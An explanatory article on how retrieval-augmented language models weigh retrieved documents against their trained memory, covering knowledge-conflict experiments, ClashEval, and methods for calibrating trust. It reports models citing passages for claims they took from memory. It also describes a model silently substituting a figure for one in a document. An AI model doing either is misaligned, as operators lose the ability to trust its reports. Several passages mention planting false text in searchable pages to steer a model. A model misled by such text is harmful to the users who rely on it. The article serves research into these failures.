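# When language models ignore retrieved documents: prompt sensitivity in retrieval-augmented generation

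## How a model can skip its retrieved documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions using a language model and a collection of documents. A search step finds passages relevant to the question, and the model receives both before it writes an answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG as the default way to give a model knowledge that its training did not supply, such as a client's files or yesterday's news. However, the model may still write exactly what it would have written without the passages.

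### One question through the pipeline

Suppose an employee asks her company's assistant, "How many weeks of parental leave do I get?" The company has already loaded its staff handbook into the system, which cut it into short chunks, converted each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stored the lists in an index. The system converts her question the same way, compares its numbers with those in the index, and retrieves the closest few chunks, say five. It pastes them into the prompt (the text that the model receives), usually with a grounding instruction, which tells the model to answer from the documents. If all goes well, one of the chunks contains the current rule, 16 weeks, and the model repeats it in its answer.

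Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced and named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks and joined a search component to BART, a text generator with about 400 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They called those parameters the parametric memory and the Wikipedia index the non-parametric memory. Parametric memory is what a model can state from its trained parameters alone.

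A language model can answer many questions from its parameters alone. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) trained models to answer questions without documents, a task they named closed-book question answering. Their best model, with around 11 billion parameters, matched the expected answer on 35.2% of Natural Questions, a set of real web queries, and on 61.6% of a trivia set. An answer that a model gives without documents is its closed-book answer. It may not look like a guess, since the paper notes that the model made up realistic-looking answers when it was unsure. The far smaller system of Lewis and colleagues, which retrieved passages from Wikipedia, reached 44.5% on Natural Questions.

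### Nothing forces the documents to matter

The model draws its answer y from a probability distribution P(y | x, D), where x is the question, D is the set of retrieved documents and the bar means "given". This distribution need not change when D changes. If P(y | x, D) equals P(y | x), the closed-book distribution, the documents have no effect on the answer.

The original design has the same loophole. It considers one document d at a time and adds up the results, as in the version that Sunil, V and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*, set out:

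P(y | x) = Σ P(d | x) · P(y | x, d)

Here P(d | x) is the weight that the search component gives to document d. If the model assigns the answer the same probability q whichever document it receives, q comes outside the sum. Because the weights sum to one, the total is q no matter how the search component weights the documents.

In early experiments on story writing, Lewis and colleagues found that the search component began to return the same documents for every input, and the generator "would learn to ignore the documents". The system then performed like BART alone. They suspected that writing stories required little factual knowledge, or that long outputs gave the search component too weak a training signal.

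The results were different for factual questions. The same researchers listed 82 world leaders who had changed between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked the system who held each post, once with a Wikipedia index from each date. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. With the wrong year's index, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. Swapping the documents changed the answers, so the system was clearly relying on them for these questions.

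Even so, the system still used its parametric memory. On Natural Questions, when no retrieved document contained the answer, it was right 11.8% of the time, perhaps with some help from clues in the passages. It can also alternate between reading and recall within a sentence. When it wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, it relied on one passage to begin the title *The Sun Also Rises*, then finished the title without depending much on any passage. BART could also complete the title without any retrieved documents.

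Lewis and colleagues trained their generator together with its search component. A typical system today instead gives documents to a general-purpose model whose weights stay fixed, so how the model uses them depends on its earlier training and on the prompt.

### Where the document drops out

A model has more chances to skip a document when it controls the search. Tang and colleagues distinguish a pipeline, in which the designer fixes the steps in advance, from an agent, in which the model chooses at run time whether and what to retrieve. A fixed pipeline that always searches puts the passages in the prompt, so the model can disregard them only when it answers. A search agent can also miss a document earlier, by not searching, not reading it or stopping too soon.

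**The model never searches.** A model can answer from outdated training data without calling its search tool. For example, it might tell a traveller that an airline includes a free cabin bag when the airline dropped the allowance after the model's training ended. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested five commercial products on facts from news articles published, as far as they could tell, after the models' training ended. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90–92% of the questions, while Mistral Small searched on about 20%. The comparison with GPT-5 mini is confounded because Mistral Small was instructed to search only for current information or obscure facts, and a fault in the test software kept that instruction from GPT-5 mini. Grok 4 Fast received the instruction and searched anyway. Skipping the search does not always produce a stale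 answer. Mistral Small chose "not enough information" on 90 of the 152 questions where it did not search.

**The model searches but doesn't open any results.** A customer asks how long she has to return a coat. The agent searches the shop's site and gets a list of titles and snippets, including one for "Returns policy". It answers "30 days" without opening that page, which now gives 14 days. This is a zero-read answer, a failure that *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (Roh and Han, 2026) documents in agents answering multi-step questions.

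**The model has the text but answers against it.** In the parental leave example, the chunk in the prompt gives 16 weeks, but an older handbook that gave 12 was on the public web when the model was trained. The model answers 12. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, which means that the document supports a different answer from the model's closed-book answer. Giving the document's answer is called context-following.

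These conflicts often arise because a fact changed over time or because the document is wrong, according to *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026). In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) give a recent example of a changed fact. Argentina's men were football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model trained before that match needs a document to get the champion right. They also point out that a model shouldn't always follow the document, since someone may have planted false text in it. A model's memory can also conflict with itself when the training data contained contradictory versions of a fact. The keynote paper *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes this related problem from conflicts between memory and documents.

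Language models often rely on a retrieved document even when they could answer from memory. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when memory and document were each enough to answer a question, the tested models drew on the document 87.1% of the time. Text in the prompt can even override a correct memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment on six models in which adding a passage, relevant or not, led them to disregard a learned answer in over 60% of cases. An explanation of why models skip documents therefore has to account for why they rely on the document for some questions and on memory for others.

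### Why the failure is hard to see

Most documents do not conflict with the model's memory. If the company had never changed its leave policy, the handbook and the model would both give 12 weeks, and a correct answer would not show which one it came from. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that when reading and recall produce the same text, no inspection of the output can determine which one the model used. This is common because the collections that systems search often cover the same sources as the training data. A company could test its assistant in January, get only correct answers, and discover that the assistant had been answering from memory only after changing the policy in March.

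Retrieval can help even when a model was trained on the text it retrieves. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch so that they knew exactly what text each had been trained on, then let the larger models retrieve either new text or text from their own training data. Retrieving the old text preserved 72–92% of the benefit of retrieving new text. A document's presence in the training data is therefore poor evidence that the model ignored it when it was retrieved.

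A model can cite a retrieved passage for a claim it drew from memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested for this by changing a fact in the retrieved passages and asking again. Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the testable claims kept the original value and so came from memory. In the four larger models, 89–100% of those claims still carried a citation, about the same rate as for claims that came from the passages.

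Abbas and colleagues then tried the standard automated check, in which a second model judges whether a passage supports a claim. It did no better than chance at picking out the claims from memory. They argue that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it has just written, so a test of agreement is bound to pass. That seems right for ordinary documents, where the passage does support the claim and the check has no error to find. It explains less about their own experiment, where the edit had removed the original value from the passages. The cited text there contradicted the claim, so the poor result is partly due to the checker failing to notice a changed date.

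More elaborate tools, called attribution methods, try to trace an answer back to the parts of the prompt that produced it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) found that when the document overlapped with the model's knowledge, all the methods it tested were close to chance at telling which of the two an answer came from.

### Prompt sensitivity

Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's behaviour caused by changing the prompt's wording or layout while keeping the question and evidence the same. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that replacing only the separator between the solved examples in a prompt changed accuracy by 30 points. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, reviews evidence that larger models and models trained to follow instructions score better on average but remain about as sensitive. In one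 family of chat models, the spread in scores across prompts was slightly larger for the 70-billion-parameter version than for the 7-billion one.

Much of that research measures accuracy on tasks without retrieved documents. Fouilhé and colleagues connect it to knowledge conflict. They gave 31 open models a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a request for the capital, and varied only the form of the request. Qwen3-14B never gave the capital it had memorised when the request was a plain question, but did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

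Even without "of course", which could be read as a hint that common knowledge is wanted, the same sentence brought back the memorised capital in 71% of cases. The result still calls for caution because the researchers gave the models raw text to continue, without the formatting a chat assistant receives. The size of the swing may not carry over to deployed products, though its direction probably does. A figure for how often a model ignores its documents therefore applies to a particular model with a particular prompt.

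Whether a model skips its documents may also depend on the individual question. In his own experiments, Sadrieh found that 54% of the variation in results on single examples came from the interaction between the prompt's wording and the example, and that one wording was rarely the best or the worst across all examples. A prompt that stops a model from skipping documents on one set of questions could therefore fail on another.

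### Two faults that resemble skipping

When a RAG system gives a wrong answer, the search step may have missed the relevant passage, so the error alone doesn't show that the model skipped anything. For example, if all five retrieved chunks concern sick leave and holidays, the model never receives the parental leave rule, so it hasn't ignored that rule if it answers "12 weeks" from memory. This problem has to be fixed in the search step, because changing the grounding instruction can't supply the missing page. Roh and Han count a case as a retrieval failure when none of the search results contains the supporting passage.

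The other fault is misreading, where the assistant uses the document but misinterprets it. For example, a chunk might grant 16 weeks to staff with more than a year of service and 8 weeks to everyone else, but the assistant tells an employee with three years of service that she gets 8.

Comparing the model's answer with its closed-book answer, the one it gives without documents, helps to separate these cases. An answer of 8, which appears only in the document, suggests misreading. An answer of 12, which is also the closed-book answer, suggests skipping, provided that the right chunk was in the prompt. Neither sign is conclusive, since a model can also arrive at its closed-book answer by misreading the document. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends measuring in layers: first whether the system found the right evidence, then whether the answer is faithful to it, and then how well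 the model uses it, which can be tested, for example, by moving the same passage to the beginning, middle or end of the prompt.

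## Swapped answers: testing memory against a document

Most documents match a model's memory, so researchers create knowledge conflicts to test which source it uses. They take a passage that supports the right answer, replace that answer with another of the same type, and see which of the two the model gives. This method is called entity substitution, where an entity is a specific item such as a person, place or date.

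### The experiment

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) started with questions that each came with a passage containing the answer. A program selected the questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or location. It then replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with another answer of the same type, picked at random from the same dataset. For example, one passage stated that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917, and the program replaced Germany with Taiwan. When the researchers asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

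The researchers tested T5, which writes its answer freely, and RoBERTa, which can only pick out a stretch of the passage. They trained the models on Natural Questions and, for some experiments, on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. At test time, each model received either the right passage or its edited version, so a failed search couldn't explain a wrong answer. They counted only the questions that the model had answered correctly with the unedited passage.

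After training on Natural Questions, T5 rarely gave the substitute answer in more than half of cases. It repeated the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and the version trained on NewsQA did so in up to 75%. Many of the remaining answers matched neither, so a contradiction can evidently lead the model to a wrong answer other than the one it memorised. For example, when a passage was edited to say that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" instead of "The Crazy Chicken", the model answered "the oiled bird".

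Larger versions of T5 relied more on memory. So did versions trained on poor search results, presumably because a model that often receives useless passages learns to answer without them. Unsurprisingly, RoBERTa almost never gave the original answer, which the edit had removed from the text, but it gave a third answer at least 15% of the time. When the researchers replaced a date or number with a name, T5 kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those in its training, which is arguably the right response to a nonsensical passage.

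### The memorization ratio

To compare models, Longpre and colleagues used the memorization ratio:

M = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions using edited passages and gives the original answer 30 times, the substitute 50 times and something else 20 times. M is 30 / (30 + 50) = 0.375. M excludes the 20 other answers, so it is higher than the share of all questions on which the model kept its answer. That share is 0.30, the same as a related measure, the bypass rate, in this example. A model that gave the original answer 3 times, the substitute 5 times and something else 92 times would also score 0.375, although it would be far worse at answering from the passages. M is therefore hard to interpret without the number of other answers.

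A low ratio can also mislead. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the lowest scores include questions for which the model may never have known the original answer. This could explain some of the 2021 results, in which T5's ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and only 1.5% on new questions with unfamiliar answers. The researchers had checked that T5 could answer with the unedited passage, but not that it could answer without one. T5 may have scored 1.5% because it relied on the passage over its memory, or because it had no answer to recall. Later experiments avoid this problem by first asking for the model's closed-book answer.

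### Awkward passages and coherent ones

A swapped name can leave the rest of the passage supporting the old answer. In an example from *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), replacing Washington, D.C. with London produces a sentence that describes London as the capital of the USA and home of the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C. A person might also have assumed the sentence contained a mistake, so this shows little about how a model treats a well-written document.

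Xie and colleagues tested eight models of the time, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They recorded each model's closed-book answer with a supporting explanation, and dropped the question if the model changed its answer after seeing its own explanation. ChatGPT then wrote a passage from scratch supporting a different answer. The model under test had to choose between its original answer, the one the passage supported and "uncertain".

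The models, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, often kept their memorised answers when given simple swaps, but the models mostly adopted the answers in the newly written passages. When two such passages were the only evidence, the memorization ratio on factual questions was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4.

Coherence is probably only part of the explanation. One of the new passages describes Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, places the royal palace there, and cites an official government website. The passage also repeats its claim and backs it with an invented authority. Swapping a name does neither, so the experiment can't separate the effects of coherence, repetition, and invented authority.

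In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics and replaced the names, numbers and dates together with invented ones. To keep the passages coherent, they followed rules that kept totals adding up and events in order. All nine models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did worse on reasoning questions whose answers had changed, by up to 15.7 points on one type of question. When the models went wrong, they rarely gave the real-world answer. Familiar material seems to help a model reason about a passage even when the model isn't recalling the answer. This test is less demanding than a single swap because the questions also use the invented names, so they are less likely to prompt the model to recall the original.

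### Prior strength and fame

Prior strength is how strongly a model favours its closed-book answer. Researchers can estimate it from the model's confidence, as in the ClashEval experiment, or from how consistently the model answers rephrased versions of a question. A substitute that is easier to measure is how well known the subject of the question is. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a question set that includes monthly Wikipedia page views for the entity in each question. Without retrieval, models did poorly on little-discussed facts, and retrieval helped most with those.

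*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* tested whether fame also predicts resistance in newer models. It paired each of 450 PopQA questions with one sentence asserting a wrong answer. In one version, the sentence came before the question. In the other, the conversation already contained the model's own answer, and the user then said that a new source disagreed. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model gave the document's answer.

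| Model | Sentence alone, obscure | Sentence alone, famous | After its own answer, obscure | After its own answer, famous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

When the models saw only the sentence, a fact's fame made little difference, except for Llama. When the model's own answer was also in the conversation, four of the five models were much less likely to give up a famous fact than an obscure one. This second version also warned the model of a disagreement, which may have caused part of the drop from the first version. The warning can't explain the gap between famous and obscure facts, since the model received it for both. Both versions used a one-sentence "document",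 which is very different from a retrieved page.

Fame is also an imperfect stand-in for prior strength, because a model may know one fact about an obscure person and not another. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked eight models to rate their own confidence. Among obscure entities, confidence was unrelated to page views but weakly correlated (0.134) with whether the model had known the particular fact.

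Another way to vary a model's prior knowledge is to ask about events from before and after its training ended. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) pairs each of 3,629 questions about news events from both periods with a generated passage supporting a false answer. The instructions allowed the models to use both the passage and their own knowledge. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer 42.7% of the time for older events and 92.0% for newer ones, while o4-mini did so 33.9% and 80.5% of the time. Without a passage, no model could answer more than 10% of the questions about newer events, so the models had little knowledge that could contradict the false passages.

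The same pattern appears within the older events. DeepSeek-V3 adopted the false answer on 91.6% of the questions it couldn't answer unaided. Its overall rate of 79.9% implies a rate of about 63% on the questions it could answer, so it usually adopted the false answer even when it knew the correct one.

However, knowledge doesn't fully explain why some models adopt the false answer more often than others. GPT-4.1 Mini and o4-mini could answer similar numbers of the older questions unaided (1,091 and 1,139 out of 1,825), but GPT-4.1 Mini adopted the document's false answer 82.1% of the time, more than twice as often as o4-mini.

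### What the task asks for

Relying on memory was correct in Lai and Huang's test because the passages were false, but it would be a mistake when the task is to report what a document says. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) studied this difference by using the same facts in several tasks. They identified facts that each model stated consistently, then supplied passages that agreed with those facts, contradicted them plausibly or contradicted them absurdly. For example, if a model said that a boulder from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction would attribute them to Mars's gravity, and an absurd one to a dance party.

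Contradictions between the passage and a model's memory made little difference when the task was to copy a sentence from the passage. When the models had to answer only from the passage, all six did worse if it contradicted their memory. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. When it had to answer only from memory, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one. It therefore had trouble ignoring either source when told to use only the other.

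The 31-point drop seems to conflict with Jeripity Venkata's results, in which eight models gave the document's answer 95–99% of the time when told to use only the document. The difference is probably due to the questions. His models only had to repeat an answer from a single sentence, which is close to copying. Sun and colleagues' passage-only task usually required some paraphrase or inference, which makes it easier for background knowledge to interfere. Some of the lost points may also be due to models having trouble reasoning about an absurd text, rather than recalling the old answer.

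A model's memory can also distort its marking of these experiments. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's marking of 50 answers with human marking. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.79, against 0.90 between the human markers. In one case, the passage recommended treating toothache with sandpaper and motor oil. The answer repeated this advice faithfully, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was harmful. Researchers who use a model to mark answers about edited documents may therefore undercount the answers that follow the document.

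### Real documents and wrong memories

Most of these experiments give a model a false document when its memory is correct. Companies usually use retrieval for the opposite purpose, to correct a model that is wrong or out of date. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, argued that the artificial set-up had exaggerated the problem. They asked models questions without documents, kept the questions where the model's answer was wrong and contradicted the real passage, and then supplied that passage. In one case the model answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, while the passage gave the illness as cholera.

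The models rarely kept their wrong answers. Across six question sets, Llama 2 7B did so in 1.6% of cases on average and Mixtral 8x7B in 2.2%, with a range for Mixtral of 0.1% to 6.2%. GPT-3.5 averaged 3.5%, though it reached 12.0% on TriviaQA. About a fifth of the answers from Llama and Mixtral changed but still counted as wrong. When the researchers checked 100 of these by hand, 42 only had the wrong format and 23 were correct.

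Kortukov and colleagues concluded that models' tendency to ignore contradictory documents is not a significant practical problem. The low rates are good evidence that a model will usually accept a correction from a relevant, truthful passage. However, the choice of questions probably helped lower the rates, because many wrong closed-book answers are guesses, and a model should give up a guess easily. In *Three Regimes*, when the prompt reminded Llama 4 Maverick of its earlier answer, the model switched to the document's answer on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong without a document, but on only 56.6% of those it had got right. The other four models showed little or no gap, so this explanation may not apply to every model.

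A wrong answer that used to be right, such as the 12-week leave rule, is more worrying because it may appear many times in the training data. Kortukov and colleagues did not report outdated answers separately from guesses, so the rate for outdated answers could be higher than their averages.

### When the old answer appears in the text

In the failures that remained in the 2024 experiment, the wrong remembered answer often appeared somewhere in the passage. One question asked who the main performer was at the Super Bowl 50 halftime show. The passage said that Coldplay headlined, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests, but the model kept its closed-book answer, Beyoncé. For Llama 2 7B, the wrong answer appeared in the passage in 33–88% of the failures, depending on the question set, compared with 5–28% of all the conflicts. Kortukov and colleagues call this effect parametric bias.

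A passage that names several candidates may be harder to read, so the researchers also tried adding the model's wrong answer after the passage, under the label "Unrelated text". On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, this raised the rate at which Llama 2 7B kept its wrong answer from 0.4% to 12.0%. GPT-3.5's rate rose only from 0.1% to 0.5% on SQuAD, but from 12.0% to 21.5% on TriviaQA.

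When they instead masked the wrong answer wherever it occurred naturally, the models kept it slightly less often but did not become more accurate overall. Some of the failures had apparently been reading errors as well. The paper also reports no comparison in which the added text was a wrong answer the model had not given, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from memory and how much from the presence of another candidate answer.

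Experiments with several passages gave similar results. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4's memorization ratio rose from 8.9% to 65.4% when one passage supported its closed-book answer and one opposed it. With two passages opposing the answer and one supporting it, the ratio was still 50.3%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports a similar bias towards the original answer in an earlier system that read many passages at once, when only some of them had been edited. Favouring prior knowledge is often sensible when sources disagree, but it is harder to justify when a passage mentions the old answer only in passing, as in the Super Bowl case.

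Such mentions are common in real documents. Kortukov and colleagues took questions whose answers change over time and checked the web page that contained each current answer. The model's closed-book answer appeared on 23–33% of these pages, depending on the model, and 44–62% of those answers were wrong. So roughly 10–21% of the pages contained the model's own wrong answer. Similarly, a staff handbook might announce that parental leave "has increased from 12 to 16 weeks", which repeats the model's old answer while correcting it.

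## When the document is wrong: the ClashEval experiment

In many of the experiments above, the documents that contradicted the model were either all false or all true, so a model could do well by always ignoring documents or always following them. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested models on the same questions with both correct and altered documents. To do well, a model had to work out whether the document or its own answer was right.

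### Errors of different sizes

The researchers used GPT-4o to write more than 1,200 questions from web pages. The questions covered drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, and years, names and places from Wikipedia articles. The researchers used the passage containing each answer as the correct document, then made versions with errors of different sizes. They multiplied doses, records and news figures by ten factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by up to a century in 20-year steps. They changed names and places slightly, significantly or comically, so Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface. These graded errors show how wrong a document has to be before a model rejects it, which a simple entity substitution does not.

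Six leading models of the time answered each question without a document and then with one. The table covers the questions on which either the model's first answer or the document was right, but not both. The remaining answers matched neither.

| Model | Document wrong: followed it (%) | Document wrong: kept own correct answer (%) | Document right: followed it (%) | Document right: kept own wrong answer (%) |
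|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 90.1 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 88.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 86.0 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 90.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 84.1 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3 | 52.9 | 20.8 | 79.3 | 4.1 |

All six models usually accepted a correction. When only the document was right, they kept their own wrong answer in 4.1–7.4% of cases, which fits the low rates that Kortukov and colleagues found with real documents. They far more often made the opposite error of trusting a wrong document. When only the model was right, GPT-4o switched to the document's answer in 60.8% of cases, and even Claude Opus did so in 31.3%.

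The paper's accuracy score gives the two situations equal weight, so a model that always followed the document would score 50%, as would one that always kept its own answer. Llama 3 scored 50.0%, GPT-3.5 53.9%, GPT-4o 61.5% and Claude Opus 74.3%. Llama 3 did badly partly because it often gave an answer that came from neither source. The paper also gives GPT-4o's rate of following wrong documents as 30.4%, which is the same result calculated as a share of the cases in both situations combined.

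Adding four related documents to the prompt made the models harder to mislead. GPT-4o followed the wrong document in 38.3% of cases, down from 58.2% in a matching run with one document. Claude Opus improved less, from 28.7% to 23.7%, and it also followed correct documents less often (77.8%, down from 90.1%).

### Confidence and the size of the error

Wu and colleagues then examined when a model keeps its own answer. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a probability. To measure prior strength, the researchers averaged the token probabilities in the closed-book answer. They sorted the answers into ten bands by this average and fitted a line to show how the rate of following the document changed across the bands.

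In the first version of the paper, *How faithful are RAG models?* (2024), the slope of this line for GPT-4 averaged −0.23 across the six subjects. At that slope, GPT-4 would follow the document about 11.5 percentage points less often when its closed-book answer has a probability of 0.9 than when it has a probability of 0.4. The slope was steepest for years (−0.45) and shallowest for news (−0.10), where GPT-4 could rarely answer without the document. Because the line runs through the averages of whole bands, it shows a trend but not how well confidence predicts the model's choice on any single question.

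The models also followed a document less often when its value was further from their own answer. If a model's own answer for a maximum dose is 20 mg, it is more likely to switch to a document's value of 24 mg than to one of 200 mg. For errors of the same size, Claude Opus followed the document 30% less often than GPT-4o.

This tendency helps a model reject misprints, but the distance between two answers can't show which one is wrong. If the model's memory is badly wrong, a correct document's answer will also be far from the model's. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) makes this point formally and tests it on Llama 3.1 8B by measuring how far a wrong document shifts the model's predictions. The average shift was 0.375 when the model knew the right answer and 0.367 when it didn't, so the size of the shift wasn't useful for deciding whether to trust the model.

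### Strict, loose and standard prompts

The first version of the paper also compared three prompts on GPT-4. The standard prompt came from templates in two popular libraries for building RAG systems. The strict prompt required the model to follow the document literally, and the loose prompt encouraged it to use its judgement.

GPT-4 followed the document more often with the strict prompt than with the standard one at every level of confidence. With the loose prompt, it followed the document much less often when it was confident of its closed-book answer, and the rate fell more steeply as confidence rose. The loose wording therefore gave the model's confidence more influence over the answer, rather than just lowering trust in all documents equally. Wu and colleagues report that even with the strict prompt, a confident model sometimes returned to its own answer.

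ClashEval reports this comparison as a graph of how often GPT-4 followed the document, without separate accuracy figures for each prompt. It is therefore unclear whether the loose prompt mainly helped GPT-4 reject wrong documents or also led it to reject many right ones.

### A correction based on token probabilities

The researchers used the link with confidence to design a simple correction. The system collects two answers from the model, one with the document and one without, and keeps the answer with the higher average token probability. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%.

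However, comparing raw probabilities favours the document, because answers given with a document tend to have probabilities near the top of the scale, while closed-book probabilities are spread almost evenly. The researchers therefore tried comparing percentiles. Suppose a model answers "20 mg" without a document, with a probability of 0.80, and "30 mg" with one, with a probability of 0.95. The raw comparison gives 30 mg. But if 0.80 is higher than 90% of the model's closed-book probabilities, and 0.95 is higher than only 40% of its probabilities with documents, the percentile comparison gives 20 mg.

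The percentile version raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 75.4%. As a check, the researchers restored closed-book answers at random until the model kept wrong answers as often as it did with the percentile version, and accuracy was only 57.5%. The token probabilities therefore carry some information about which source is right.

The correction also made GPT-4o more likely to reject documents that were right. It cut the rate of following wrong documents from 60.8% to about 21%, but raised the rate of keeping a wrong answer when the document was right from 4.1% to about 17%. By a rough calculation from these figures, the correction starts to lower GPT-4o's accuracy once the document is right in about three-quarters of its disagreements with the model. Wu and colleagues warn that their dataset contains more errors than real collections do, so a company with a well-kept handbook could easily be past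 that point. The correction also needs access to token probabilities, which some providers don't offer.

### When it is right to skip a document

One view is that the document should override the model's memory because the operator, the company running the system, chose it. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) treats faithfulness to the supplied text as crucial for reliable deployment, and its subtitle includes even a text that says the moon is made of marshmallows. The case is strongest for private rules. A staff handbook sets the company's leave policy, so it overrides any other figure the model remembers. An operator can also trace an error to a page and correct the page, which is much easier than correcting a model's memory.

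A model may override a retrieved document without any indication that it has done so. Wu and colleagues consider a system that extracts figures from a financial document containing a typo. The model might detect the error, but the operator wouldn't know what number it had substituted. For this kind of task, a model that reports the discrepancy is more useful than one that silently picks either figure.

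The other view is that trust should depend on the evidence. Many systems search the open web, where the operator hasn't chosen the pages. In May 2024, Google's AI search summaries advised people to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks. Pham Van and Tran trace the advice to a joke on a forum and a satirical article. Anyone who can add a page to the collection can also plant text to influence a model that always follows its documents.

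Lai and Huang measured this risk in newer models with their planted false passages. When told to check the passage but treat it as the main source, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer on 74.8% of questions about older events, up from 42.7% when it could weigh the passage against its own knowledge. The change in instructions replaced 552 correct answers with false ones. When told to put its own knowledge first and warned that the passage might mislead, the model answered 546 of those questions correctly again.

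With true passages, accuracy was nearly the same under that last instruction as under the one that let the model weigh both sources. This is good evidence for relying on memory when a question concerns well-known past events, but weaker evidence when the facts have changed, because a true passage about an old event usually agrees with what the model remembers.

### Setting trust by how often documents are right

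Pham Van and Tran argue that neither view works as a general rule. Let π be the share of documents that are right. If a system handles disagreements in the same way whatever π is, its expected score is

S(π) = π · S(right) + (1 − π) · S(wrong)

where S(right) is its score when the document is right and S(wrong) is its score when the document is wrong. The ClashEval figures for GPT-4o give an example. Its accuracy would be 0.903π + 0.327(1 − π), which is 61.5% if the document is right in half of the disagreements and 87.4% if it is right in 95% of them. Each fixed rule gives a straight line of this kind. A system that knows π can switch to whichever rule is best at that point, so it never does worse than any single line.

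To test this, they took questions with supporting facts from Wikidata, a public database, and varied whether those facts were right or wrong. They scored 13 existing methods by the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With Qwen3.5-35B, the methods that followed the supplied facts, or left the choice to the model, scored 64 to 72 when the facts were right and −57 to −74 when the fact that gave the answer was wrong. Two methods that put the model's memory first avoided most of that drop, but scored only 40 and 1 when the facts were right.

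In their own system, the operator states π. The model first writes down what it knows about the question, and a small trained classifier then estimates the chance that each candidate answer is right. For an answer taken from the document, the system adjusts the odds:

new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

Here π₀ is the share of right documents in the classifier's training data, which was 25%. Suppose the classifier estimates a 40% chance that the document's answer is right, or odds of 2 to 3, and the operator expects 90% of documents to be right. The system multiplies the odds by 9 ÷ (1/3) = 27, which raises them to 18 to 1, or about 95%. The system gives an answer only if its chance is above 50%, so it would give the document's answer. If the operator expected only 25% of documents to be right, the chance would stay at 40%, and the system would choose another candidate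 or decline to answer.

With the true value of π, this system beat the best existing method by up to 26 points and was never significantly worse, whatever the mix of right and wrong facts. The advantage disappeared when nearly all the facts were right, because following them is then the best policy.

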